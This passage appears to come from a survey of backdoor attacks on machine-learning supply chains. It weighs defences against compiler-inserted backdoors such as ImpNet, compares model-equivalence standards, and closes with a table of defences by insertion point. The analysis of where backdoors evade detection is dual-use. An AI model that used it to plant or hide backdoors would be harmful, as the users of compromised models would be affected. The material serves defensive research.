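The researchers object that this doubles either the running time or the hardware, which is too expensive for many products. The two runs must also stay completely separate, because if the compiler merged them into one efficient program, it could add the backdoor there. An attacker could also design a trigger that withstands noise.

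Other defences against ImpNet have similar weaknesses. Automatic analysis of the compiler's source code would miss it, because such analysis looks for faults such as memory errors and ImpNet has none. Only a line-by-line reading would find it. Compiling each layer separately would prevent a compiler from connecting the input directly to the output, but the researchers think a modified attack could overcome this. Using several different compilers would give attackers more targets.

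The argument is weaker when compilation leaves a readable graph. TVM, the compiler that Clifford and colleagues altered, can turn the whole model into machine code or keep its top-level graph in a readable file. They chose machine code because it makes the backdoor harder to see. With a readable graph, a defender could compare it with the intended architecture, as Childress and colleagues recommend for exported models, and find an extra branch that the compiler had added. Childress and colleagues caution that this works for obvious additions but often misses malicious logic that the attacker has disguised or spread through the normal layers.

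Analysing a graph can also prove that particular kinds of harm are impossible. Küchler and colleagues' analysis proves that users whose requests share a batch can't affect one another. This rules out their own data-stealing backdoor without searching for a trigger. It doesn't rule out a backdoor that changes only the answer to the request containing the trigger. The proof applies only if the analysed graph is the one that runs.

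Securing the compiler isn't sufficient either, because the attack by Chen and colleagues works with an official one. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in their models before compilation. The researchers distinguish three standards for comparing an original model $M$ with its compiled version $C$:

- **Semantic equivalence:** $M(x) = C(x)$ for every input, including the exact scores.
- **Decision equivalence:** both versions choose the same label for every input.
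- **Observable decision equivalence:** both versions choose the same label for every input in a test sample.

Rounding makes the first almost impossible to achieve, and there are too many inputs to test the second directly. Developers can test the third, but a random sample is very unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. They could at least examine the version people use by running backdoor detectors on the compiled program as well as the original.

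### Defences by insertion point

The entries below follow mostly from how the attacks and defences work. Researchers have tested few of these combinations.

| Defence | Loss code | Augmentation code | Model definition | Compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted computational graph | Detects extra passes through the model | No, the graph stays the same | Only if the expert finds the backdoor before signing | No, it covers only training |
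| Loss-value test | Detects an added term if the attack is active during the test | No | No | No |
| Source code review | Possible, especially against a known formula | Possible, but not if the harm is in a generator's weights | Possible, but reviewers did badly in experiments | Possible line by line, if the source is available |
| Pinning and signatures | Stop some substituted releases | Stop some substituted releases | Stop some substituted files | Stop some substituted releases |
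| Reproducible build | Exposes a package that doesn't match its source | Exposes a package that doesn't match its source | Little use, since the definition is usually already source code | Exposes a mismatch, unless the build tools share the infection |
| Recomputing random training steps | Detects altered updates | Detects altered examples, if the check starts from stored data | Only with an independently written definition | No, if the backdoor enters after training |
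| Comparing the final graph with a specification | No | No | Detects obvious additions | Detects obvious additions, if a readable graph remains |
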